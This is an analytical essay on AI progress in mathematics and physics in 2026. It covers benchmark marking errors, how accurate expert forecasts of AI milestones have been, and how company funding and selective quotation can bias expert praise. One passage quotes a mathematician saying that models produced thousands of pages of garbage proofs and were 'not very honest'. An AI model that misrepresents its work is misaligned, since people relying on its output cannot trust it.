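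Astra initially scored a little under 90%. The organisers gave it the experts' solutions and asked it to find its own errors, but it attributed the discrepancies to errors in the experts' solutions. The organisers then asked the experts to check their calculations, and in each of these cases the experts found a subtle mistake of their own. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin admitted to Kagan-Kans that he had written one of the wrong answers. He now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and he says it finds something to comment on in almost all of them.

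If the score rose from just under 90% to 98%, roughly one in ten of the experts' answers was wrong. The experts were working on problems they had chosen themselves and had good reason to be careful.

The experts' second opinion seems more credible than their first, although they had seen Astra's objections by then, and a fluent objection can persuade people who ought to stand firm. A physicist who rechecks a calculation can find the line where it fails, and these physicists were admitting errors in their own work. The organisers also had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI, since Netrapalli works for a competitor, where Raju had spent a sabbatical.

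The score of 49 is a little less certain than it looks. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have agreed and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them. This can't have happened often with answers that are hard to guess, but it could happen if both relied on the same faulty formula in the literature. Chandra and colleagues also ran each system only once. If the fifty problems are treated as a random sample, a score of 49 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

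The organisers are careful about what the result means for physics. The problems were "turn-the-crank" ones, in which a researcher applies known techniques to a slightly different case. Before that stage, a physicist has to choose a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation. In their experience, AI agents were poor at judging which questions are interesting and at switching to an easier one when stuck. The organisers admit that they could not measure this and that other researchers may have found otherwise, so their evidence on the agents' judgement is much weaker than their evidence on calculation.

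### Correct answers that experts marked wrong

The faulty answers in TheoPhysEval were part of a wider pattern. Until the autumn of 2026, frontier models' low scores on several well-known physics tests made it seem that they still struggled with advanced physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a team based mainly at Yale, had physicists re-examine six of these tests. On the three that draw on existing exercises and examinations, the physicists reviewed 152 cases that had been marked wrong and found that the model had made a real mistake in only four.

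Some of the other errors came from the marking. In one problem, the solver must find the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth sits on top. Each ball has weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the official answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the marking program compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit. In other cases the official answer was wrong, or the question left out information the solver needed.

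After the reviewers corrected the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of very hard questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. But the number of questions fell from 202 to 116, so the model went from about 96 correct answers to about 91. Its score rose because the reviewers removed faulty questions, some of which may also have been hard. A test on the physics of solids and liquids gives better evidence, because the reviewers repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one. On that test, the model went from about 31 correct answers to about 43. On four of the six tests, the reviewers looked only at questions that the model had apparently failed on every attempt, so they would have missed wrong answers marked as right.

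Penadés and the physicists made opposite errors, though both compared the machine's answer with an expert's own work. Penadés thought the machine had done something extraordinary because its answer matched his, while the organisers of the physics test assumed a mistake because the machine's answer differed from Karch's. Correcting the errors took different evidence. Penadés needed to look at what the system had read, since his hypothesis was correct and more experiments would not have helped. The physicists had to redo the calculation, and what Astra had read did not matter.

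A second expert who has not seen the answer could catch either error. Google could have given the 2023 paper to another microbiologist and asked for five hypotheses. If she had suggested tails from outside the cell within an afternoon, nobody would have described it as a ten-year problem. Ansari and colleagues did something similar for CritPt, a test of research-level physics. They could not obtain the official answers, so their physicists worked out their own. GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored 32% on 70 questions. Graded against the new answers, it scored 83% on the 56 questions the physicists covered, before they had repaired any of them.

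### Where seven physicists agree

Kagan-Kans spoke to Raju and half a dozen other theoretical physicists in the autumn of 2026, and all of them described AI as beginning to transform their field. Juan Maldacena, one of its most eminent figures, uses it for literature searches and for calculations that would once have been too long. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard counted 20 sessions running on his computer during the interview, each with 10 to 20 agents, according to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the interviews. Kagan-Kans did not choose the physicists at random, and keen users may have been more willing to talk, but all seven were describing their own daily work, which they know at first hand.

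More calculation produces more papers to read. Theoretical physicists posted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory between January and October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The largest yearly rise in the previous two decades had been 8%. Schwartz thinks many of these papers are badly written but that the science is probably sound. He can't be sure, because nobody has time to read them all.

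The physicists also seem to agree that AI has not yet made a major discovery in physics. The nearest candidate was OpenAI's proof in October that Yang–Mills theory, a theory of the strong nuclear force, makes mathematical sense. A committee of experts accepted the proof, but Karch said that physicists didn't care because they had assumed the result all along. A mathematician could reasonably call the same proof a milestone, so how important a result seems to a journalist depends partly on which profession they consult.

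Schwartz and Raju disagree about what comes next. Schwartz is sure that by the summer of 2027 AI will take most of the creative steps and write whole papers alone, and that a year later people won't understand what it is doing. Raju expects AI to do the calculating and people the thinking for at least a few more months, and says he doesn't know what will follow. Daniel Harlow of MIT points out that nobody can give a machine-checked certificate for a theory of quantum gravity, the missing theory that would combine gravity with quantum mechanics, and that it isn't even clear what the rules would be. Harlow and Schwartz could both be right, because AI might soon write papers by itself on quantum gravity without anybody being able to tell whether they describe the real world.

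Some of the disagreement is about what people want from physics, not what AI can do. Schwartz, Maldacena and Harlow were asked whether they would accept a theory of quantum gravity from a machine if it meant the end of physics as a human activity. Schwartz said he would. Maldacena didn't mind who created the knowledge as long as people could understand it. Harlow would turn the offer down, and said he would probably go and play the piano in a bar instead of looking at the theory. A journalist who asked these three whether AI is good for physics would get three different answers, even though they largely agree on what it can do.

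On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, posted a new proposal for quantum gravity. He said he had worked out several of its calculations and proofs over months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra. People on social media soon announced that AI had discovered the theory of everything. Other physicists can check the calculations, but Karch says the field is short of experiments rather than ideas. To see the quantum effects of gravity directly, physicists would need a particle collider about a thousand trillion times as powerful as the largest existing one. With today's technology, its radius would be hundreds of light years.

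## How well experts have predicted AI progress

Matthew Schwartz predicted that AI will be writing whole physics papers alone by the summer of 2027, and anyone who follows physics will be able to check this then. Andreas Karch's claim that the field is short of experiments rather than ideas cannot be checked on a set date, because it is a judgment about the current state of physics. Timothy Gowers made the same kind of judgment when he called the unit distance proof a milestone.

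An expert's reading of an AI milestone can be wrong, but somebody usually has to redo the expert's work to find out, as the physicists did when they rechecked their own answers. Experts may never agree on how hard a problem was. A forecast that names an event, a date and a probability is much easier to score, because a layperson only has to wait. But she can't judge how good an expert's readings are from a record of forecasts. For example, Daniel Litt was right that the unit distance proof was correct, but he expects to lose a bet on what AI will be able to do by 2030.

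### A tournament in 2022

The largest test of experts' forecasts on several kinds of risk ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the test and describes it in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the outcomes of 38 were known by mid-2025.

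The experts and superforecasters predicted when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One did in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. AI systems also scored higher on three other tests than either group expected. On average, the experts had given the four actual results a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

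The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. For Olympiad gold the scores are:

- experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835
- superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955
- somebody who just said 50%, as if tossing a coin: (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25

Both groups scored far worse than a 50% forecast would have, but one question isn't enough to show that they were bad forecasters. An event with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. Someone who gives 8.6% to twelve events, one of which happens, scores 0.835 once and 0.007 eleven times, for an average of 0.076, while someone who gives 50% to each averages 0.25. The other three AI results make bad luck a less likely explanation.

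Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individually, neither the experts nor the superforecasters beat a simple rule that the current trend would continue, or even a rule that nothing would change. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

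The experts' lead on AI is also less impressive because they did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Perhaps the experts did better on AI because specialists tend to expect a lot from technology, which would also explain why their hydrogen forecasts were further off.

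The tournament recruited people who knew about threats to humanity, so it is only indirect evidence about mathematicians. Quanta Magazine reported that the Olympiad results shocked mathematicians too, but a Brier score can't be calculated from surprise alone. The evidence about mathematicians comes mostly from a few individual records.

### What Tao expected

In June 2023, GPT-4 could imitate an expert's mathematical prose, but the content was often nonsense. Tao nevertheless predicted in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* that the AI of 2026, "when used properly", would be a "trustworthy co-author" for mathematicians, provided it had tools such as proof checkers, internet search and algebra software.

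In March 2026, he told a conference that AI models were "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics, according to Nicholson's *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (2026), which OpenAI published on its own site. Eighteen months earlier, he had compared working with one of the company's models to advising a mediocre graduate student. His 2026 assessment broadly matched what he had predicted for that year's models.

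It was less clear that spring whether the models were trustworthy. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt said that the models in the first round of First Proof had solved about eight of the ten problems but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", and that they were "not very honest". Tao's condition partly answers this, since a proof checker rejects the garbage. The words "when used properly" make his prediction harder to test, because anyone could blame a failure on the user. Even so, a fair judge would call the prediction correct, and by November it looked modest. Levent Alpöge says that Claude outpaced him near the end of the Riemann proof, which few people would say of an ordinary co-author.

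In his essay, Tao also predicted shocking demonstrations, embarrassing mistakes and controversies. All of these have happened, but he deserves little credit because they were almost certain to happen.

Tao's next forecast was too cautious. In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed him, Gowers and Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, when it introduced FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems by more than 60 mathematicians. All three thought that AI could in principle do mathematical research without people. When asked whether it would do so within three or four years, Tao said "I don't see that happening", because mathematicians would first need a lot of experience working alongside it. Less than two years later, OpenAI's model generated the unit distance proof in one go. Tao was wrong about AI solving a problem that somebody else has chosen, but he may have meant the whole of research,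 including the choice of what to study, and he could still turn out to be right about that.

Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so", but "not in the next year" and "almost certainly in the next 100 years". This wide range is honest about his uncertainty, but it will be a long time before anyone can show it was wrong. Gowers gave no date, but he said that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that had just come close to Olympiad gold, was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. He had therefore been underestimating models that already existed.

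### Forecasts of FrontierMath scores

None of the three mathematicians predicted a FrontierMath score in those interviews, but other people did, with mixed results. Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers what the best score would be at the end of the year. The median answer from 421 people was 40%, and Epoch AI later reported that the actual score was 40.7%. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, but OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24% soon afterwards.

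In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers for new forecasts about once a month. The median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The median member of the public expected 50%.

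Those forecasts were for the benchmark's first three tiers. When Epoch AI launched a much harder fourth tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The problem sets differ, so this score doesn't directly test the forecasts for the first three tiers. But a model that solves nearly all of the harder problems should do very well on the easier ones, so the experts' forecast of 75% by 2030 was almost certainly much too low.

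The newsletter's readers probably did better mainly because they were predicting one year ahead instead of five. They were also an unusual group. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for no more than five years, and half expected machines that could do every human job by 2030. That belief doesn't seem to explain their success, because readers who expected such machines later did just as well.

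### Litt's bet

In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded an AI company called Mechanize, that AI would not be writing papers as good as the best in mathematics by 2030. He gave odds of 3 to 1, so he risked three dollars to win one and would break even on average if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) lists the terms. The AI must write number theory papers that meet the 2025 standard of the *Annals of Mathematics*, without detailed guidance and with at most $100,000 spent on computing per paper. Litt decides who has won.

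In a later interview with Epoch AI, he said the AI also had to succeed repeatedly, so that one lucky counterexample wouldn't count. By then he thought 25% was a little low, and he admitted he was relying "primarily" on "vibes". He put the chance of anyone solving the Riemann hypothesis within ten years at 15%, and predicted that AI would solve none of the Millennium problems by itself in that time. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem within a year of the interview, and the Riemann proof followed two months later, with Alpöge guiding Claude.

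Litt had explained his reasoning, so readers can see where it may have gone wrong. He thought the step from Olympiad problems to good research was larger than many people believed. He wanted to see a model invent a useful definition, build a theory or ask a good question, and he had seen none of this. He expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need objects and theories that didn't yet exist. Claude may have invented some, and mathematicians will know more once they understand the proof. Or models may still lack these abilities, and famous problems may need them less often than he supposed.

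The results of First Proof in February 2026 were better than Litt had expected, and prompted him to write an essay. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he said that he now expected to lose the bet and that he had been "not correctly calibrated as to the capabilities of existing models". He thought the mistake showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content. It still matters for forecasting, because someone who underestimates what models can already do will predict too low a level for 2030, even if he is right about the speed of progress.

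By April 2026, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, gave Besiroglu a 63% chance of winning. The bet is still open. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would not count, because the company spent far more on it than the bet's $100,000 limit.

### Bloom's top ten

On 16 April 2026, Thomas Bloom published a list of his top ten Erdős problems. AI had solved several easier ones, and some people had concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and that nobody had bothered with them. Bloom wanted to show them problems that mathematicians had studied intensively for decades. The unit distance problem was his only choice from discrete geometry, and OpenAI announced a solution to it 34 days later.

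Bloom's list gave his judgement of which problems mattered, and the other mathematicians' reactions to the proof suggest that he chose well. It can't be scored as a forecast because it contained no dates or probabilities. He wrote afterwards, in his contribution to Alon and colleagues, that he had believed AI would eventually make progress on at least a couple of the ten problems but had not expected it a month later. Nobody could have shown from the list that he had misjudged the timing, so his admission makes him more believable.

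### How the wording decides the score

In August and September 2025, the expert panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. About a year later, AI had solved two of the problems. The experts were plainly surprised, but their first forecast will probably get an excellent score.

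The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and its rules require at least two years to pass after publication. A proof published in 2026 can't meet that condition before 2028. If the question does resolve as "no", an expert who said 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who helps to run the panel, spotted the rule and said 2%. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explained that this would "reflect well on my Brier score eventually". His forecast was sensible for the question as written, but it is almost no evidence of how capable he expected AI to be in 2027.

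In his later forecasts, Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median expert's figure, chiefly because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Many of the experts who gave low probabilities ignored this remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited an independent authority, the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that mathematics was "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. OpenAI had a proof fifteen months later. Hassabis was wrong about which company would succeed, and his date was a couple of months early, but he was much closer than the institute's president.

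Forecasts can also be misreported. One Forecasting Research Institute question asked what the average panellist would say in 2030 about how fast AI had progressed, which is different from asking how fast it will progress. Comments under *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute changed its description of the answers after readers complained.

### Whether the errors run in one direction

Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. The tournament's experts did so in 2022, Tao in 2024, and Litt and the expert panel in 2025. Gowers bet in the companion paper that progress would not level off, and he has been right so far.

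The pattern is weaker among the AI Digest's readers, who expected models to score 88% on a test of software repairs, when the best score was 80.9%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. But they underestimated AI's progress in cybersecurity contests and guessed that three leading AI companies would have yearly revenue of $16 billion, when it reached $30.4 billion.

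Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows the same mixture in one person's forecasts. In January 2026, its author predicted two AI milestones in each of five areas, giving one an 80% chance of being reached that year and the other a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI had more or less reached both mathematical milestones. Several models had perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, and AI had produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, although perhaps not a paper clear enough to publish. But no AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and the author wasn't sure that one could manage a child's birthday party. Some people had told the author in January that the predictions were too optimistic.

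These examples include few independent errors. Three forecasters, in 2022, 2024 and 2025, were all wrong about the same burst of progress in mathematics, so counting them as three separate failures exaggerates the case against experts. Unexpectedly fast progress also gets more attention than unexpectedly slow progress. Newspapers widely report an Olympiad medal that comes early, but rarely report that AI still can't plan a wedding.

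A listener should probably move mathematicians' past timelines for solving problems somewhat earlier, but this correction can go too far. Some of the readers who overestimated scores on the software test had argued, correctly, that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise. The experts have also already begun to correct themselves. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, the panel's average estimate of AI's importance in 2040 had risen by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

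Recent expert forecasts may still have been too low. In one survey, experts predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. The survey ran for three weeks, and before it closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

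### Credit for changing one's mind

Litt's statement of February 2026 should count in his favour, mainly because he made it three months before the unit distance proof and nine months before the Riemann proof. Anyone who accepted his revised view was better prepared for both. If he had waited until December, people would have learned nothing from the statement that wasn't already in the news.

Forecasting contests handle changed forecasts fairly by averaging a person's score over the whole time the question is open. Suppose a question is open for a year and the event happens at the end. An expert who gives it 25% for nine months and 70% for the last three gets an average Brier score of 0.44, where lower is better. One who stays at 25% gets 0.56, and one who says 70% from the start gets 0.09. The expert who changed her mind gets some credit, but her first nine months still count against her.

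Experts may change their opinion of AI because the models have improved or because they had misjudged them. Tao compared AI to a mediocre graduate student in 2024. His much more favourable assessment in 2026 was of different models, so both may have been accurate. Litt, by contrast, said that he had misjudged the models he was already using. A journalist who writes that both men "came round" on AI would obscure this difference.

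Listeners can also reward revision too generously, which would let an expert make careless forecasts and keep a good reputation by apologising for each one. Many experts never gave a number, so they have nothing to revise, and next to Litt they can look as though they had been right all along.

### The predictions people remember

Tao's 2023 prediction is easier to remember than his 2024 forecast because it named a year and came true. Anyone who knew only one of them would misjudge his skill as a forecaster, overrating him based on the 2023 prediction or underrating him based on the 2024 one.

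An expert can seem good at forecasting by chance alone if people forget the failed predictions. Suppose an expert makes ten bold, independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one comes true is about 65%. If newspapers then mention only the successes, readers won't see that nine out of ten such predictions fail.

People can also remember experts' predictions unfairly. After the Olympiad results of July 2025, Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", in a post that Willison (2025) saved. Sixteen months later, an AI had produced a proof. People are likely to repeat the words "Obviously not", which now look foolish, but Litt had said only that a proof wasn't clearly in sight, and he had added that some or all of the obstacles to AI research might soon disappear.

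Measuring how well experts predict AI progress requires recording everyone's predictions in advance and scoring all of them. *2025 in AI predictions* is an amateur attempt at this, a public list that includes failures as well as successes. In one entry, Jessica Taylor guessed in 2023 that AI in 2025 would still be unable to solve a certain kind of word puzzle that is easy for people. She marked the prediction "False; I underestimated LLM progress".

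## Independence from the companies, and from the profession's own interests

A scored list of predictions would show how often an expert is wrong, but not why. If she keeps overrating one company's models, she may be excited by AI, or the company may be funding her research. An expert is captured when money, access, publicity or loyalty biases her judgement. This can happen without her noticing, so her sincere denial doesn't rule it out.

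A company can also mislead the public with completely honest experts by choosing which of them the public hears from. Checking each expert's finances won't reveal this selection effect.

### Five routes to a favourable comment

- A company can pay experts or their institutions. Gualtieri (2026), in *Mathematics and the LLM*, accuses large companies of using funding to "pull mathematicians into their orbit for private gain". The Simons Foundation, a large funder of mathematics, started a $15 million effort in October 2026 to help mathematicians deal with AI. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI help to fund it, so they are paying towards workshops on standards for evaluating AI. A job offer is worth far more to an individual than a grant. Quanta Magazine tells of Ernest Ryu, who used ChatGPT to prove a 42-year-old conjecture and took leave from UCLA a few months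 later to work for OpenAI.
- It can give them early access. Mathematicians who see a result before their colleagues do may want the next invitation too. OpenAI also offers a much weaker inducement to many more people. In its announcement of ten results in August 2026, OpenAI said it was giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models.
- It can do research with them. They learn how the system behaves, but they also share the credit when it does well.
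- It can give them publicity, by putting them on a stage or quoting them in an announcement that millions of people read.
- It can choose whom to ask and which answers to show. This last route doesn't change anybody's mind, so strictly speaking it isn't capture.

### OpenAI's first readers

OpenAI chose the mathematicians who saw the unit distance proof before the public did, but payment is unlikely to have influenced them much. The acknowledgements in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues list universities, research councils and charities, but no AI company. The Astera Foundation, for instance, supports Gowers's work on automatic theorem proving.

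Acknowledgements cover past funding, however, but not future jobs. Jacob Tsimerman wrote in the companion paper that he would accept the proof "for any journal without hesitation", and in July he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that he was discussing a job in May. His high opinion of the proof may have led him to the job, rather than the other way round. A careful reader can ignore his comment and lose very little, because Gowers, who didn't join, said much the same about the *Annals of Mathematics*.

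OpenAI's selection of comments is easier to examine, since its announcement and the companion paper are both public. In the paper, Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about discrete geometry, and answered "a moderated yes". OpenAI quoted that paragraph but left out his comment in the next one that some people in the field might be disappointed by "how little this tells us", because the proof introduced no powerful new geometric tools. The announcement's main text also quoted Gowers's word "milestone" without his suggestion that AI might have an advantage only in certain styles of problem, and it omitted Melanie Matchett Wood's warning about the proofs that AI gets wrong.

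None of these quotations was false, and OpenAI linked to the full paper. The company also published how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing power, which is more than most announcements offer. But it chose the problem for that test after a model had already solved it.

Wood's and Bloom's reservations suggest that OpenAI did not choose only admirers. It had a good reason to approach people like Daniel Litt, who could check the number theory. But outsiders don't know how many people it approached. Scientific American named Litt, Will Sawin and Gowers and mentioned "a number of other mathematicians". If several others read the proof and found it dull, the nine published comments would give too favourable an impression.

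Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia, complains in *About that Erdős problem* that the announcement came while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the nine had almost nothing to say about the industry. He thought Victor Wang came closest, by asking whether mathematicians who post their papers online want AI companies to use them. The omission is understandable, since the nine were writing about a proof. But investors may take experts' answers about a theorem as support for the company that asked for them.

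### How selection weakens praise

Some invented numbers show how much the choice of expert can matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a new result is a true milestone and a 50% chance that it is something less. Suppose also that an expert praises a true milestone with probability 0.9 and a lesser result with probability 0.3. If the listener picks one expert at random and that expert praises the result, the probability of a true milestone becomes

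0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

Now suppose the company asks six experts, who judge independently, and shows the public one who praised the result. With a true milestone, it will almost certainly find at least one (1 − 0.1⁶, or 99.9999%). With a lesser result it will still find one 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). The listener's belief should therefore rise only to

0.999999 / (0.999999 + 0.882) ≈ 53%.

The expert the company presents may be honest and may use exactly the same words in both cases, but the praise is weaker evidence in the second because the company could nearly always have found somebody to give it. A listener should be about 99.9% sure of a milestone if all six experts praised the result, but only about 0.02% sure if the other five declined to. Real experts talk to each other and share blind spots, so the true figures would be less extreme.

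The same calculation can include capture. If a grant makes an expert twice as likely to praise a lesser result, at 0.6 instead of 0.3, praise from that expert, picked at random, would raise the listener's belief to 60%. So in this example, praise from an honest expert whom the company selected from six is less informative than praise from a partly captured expert picked at random. The ranking depends on the numbers, but journalists who ask only "did they pay you?" may be missing the larger problem. They could also ask the company how many people it consulted.

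### Terence Tao, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Tao has often appeared in public with AI companies. On 4 March 2026, he discussed AI and mathematics at UCLA with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and another OpenAI employee moderated. It was their third such conversation, according to the transcript in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). OpenAI had hosted an earlier one online in December 2024. The UCLA session was part of *Accelerating Math and Theoretical Physics with AI*, an event OpenAI held with the university's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics.

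OpenAI put a video of the March conversation on its website, and Nicholson then turned Tao's remarks at the event into the "ready for primetime" article, which the company labelled "Use Case". Tao's reason was that AI in mathematics and theoretical physics now "saves more time than it wastes". A tool that wastes twenty minutes and saves thirty would meet that standard, but few people who read only the headline would guess the standard was so low. Further down, Nicholson writes that Tao found the models to be useful assistants but not peers.

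Tao was more reserved on stage than the headline suggests. He said he had not yet found AI useful "at the deepest level" of solving a problem, and that it had not really helped with the Erdős problems that mathematicians had already given a lot of attention. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI announced that its model had solved one of those. The company's hospitality, if it had any effect on him, didn't make him exaggerate what AI was about to do, and the publicity probably misled readers more than it influenced him.

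His work with Google DeepMind was a closer tie. From January 2025, he and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University worked with two of the company's mathematicians on AlphaEvolve, a system that writes computer programs and repeatedly improves them to find better solutions. By late May, they had tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36 and did worse on the other eight.

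Companies seldom publish a count like this, with the failures included. Outsiders could not have produced it, because AlphaEvolve wasn't publicly available. In this case, joint research gave the public better information than a more distant expert could have. But the team selected its own problems, and anyone who works on a project for months has some reason to think it was worth the time. Gómez-Serrano was modest about the results, saying that an expert could have matched any one of them with a few months' work.

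Tao is a good source on what these systems are like to use and how often AlphaEvolve failed. A buyer choosing between Google's models and OpenAI's should consult someone who has worked with neither company, although Tao's ties to both make him less likely to favour either.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 with interviews of Tao, Gowers and Richard Borcherds, but did not say that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. It disclosed this on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record score by its o3 model. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark told her they had not known about OpenAI's special access. By 21 January, Fortune had covered the dispute in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s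 critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

Tamay Besiroglu, who worked for Epoch AI at the time and would bet against Litt two months later, admitted that Epoch AI should have been more open. He explained that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding some of them back for its own checks.

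Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. The public version of o3 scored less than half of what OpenAI had announced when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but it was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested and had probably used less computing power. The secrecy still did harm, because it kept readers from taking OpenAI's funding and access into account until the day in December 2024 when they read about the record score, and kept some contributors from considering them when deciding whether to help.

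How the funding bears on the three Fields medallists' comments is less clear. If they didn't know about OpenAI's role, gratitude to the company can't have influenced them. They also said the problems were extremely hard, which would have been just as true if somebody else had paid.

### What medicine has measured

Nobody has measured how much company ties affect experts' comments on AI results, but medical researchers have studied a similar question for decades. Goldman's example, in which sponsors' reports on cancer drugs were much less often unfavourable, came from a single study. Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined evidence from 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. The papers compared research sponsored by the makers of drugs and medical devices with research that had other funding.

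Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of the independent studies of a drug reached a favourable conclusion, for example, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 80% of the sponsored ones did. The usual checks of a study's quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did slightly better on one of them, keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting the treatment.

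The comparison with drug trials holds better for AI benchmark scores than for mathematical proofs. A drug company can compare its product with a weak rival or choose a convenient dose, and so get a favourable number that is still accurate. An AI company can likewise choose favourable conditions for a benchmark, but it can't make a false theorem pass in Lean by choosing who pays for the check.

The most relevant finding in Lundh and colleagues' review is that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones, with a ratio of 0.83. Something similar could easily happen with AI milestones. Two mathematicians might agree on every line of a proof, but the one with a company grant might say that it changes everything while the other calls it a nice result.

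Even so, the medical ratios shouldn't be applied to mathematicians. The review covered whole studies, which cost sponsors large sums, whereas most experts who comment on AI results give a few hours of their time. Companies may also sponsor research on the drugs they expect to do well, which would account for some of the difference. A better test for AI would be to collect comments on the same results from mathematicians with and without company ties, hide the names, and have readers rate how favourable each comment is. There are probably enough comments on the October 2026 results to try this.

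### Experts who criticise their partners

Ties to AI companies do not always keep experts from criticising them. Tao has such ties, yet in the autumn of 2026 he objected on the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough* quotes his complaint that a rumour of somebody's research can now set off a huge AI effort "to flatten it". In the fuller text that Willison (2026) saved, he compares good open problems to a resource that companies are mining and cannot renew. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, that the companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark was harming the subject. EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026) reports that he also criticised the effect of OpenAI's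 October release on young mathematicians.

These criticisms are good evidence that OpenAI had not bought Tao's silence. They are weaker evidence that he judges AI's ability independently, because they are all about how the company behaves. He even takes that ability for granted, since a weak model couldn't flatten anyone's research. An expert could be furious with a company and still overrate its product. The reservations Tao expressed on OpenAI's own stage in March are better evidence of that independence.

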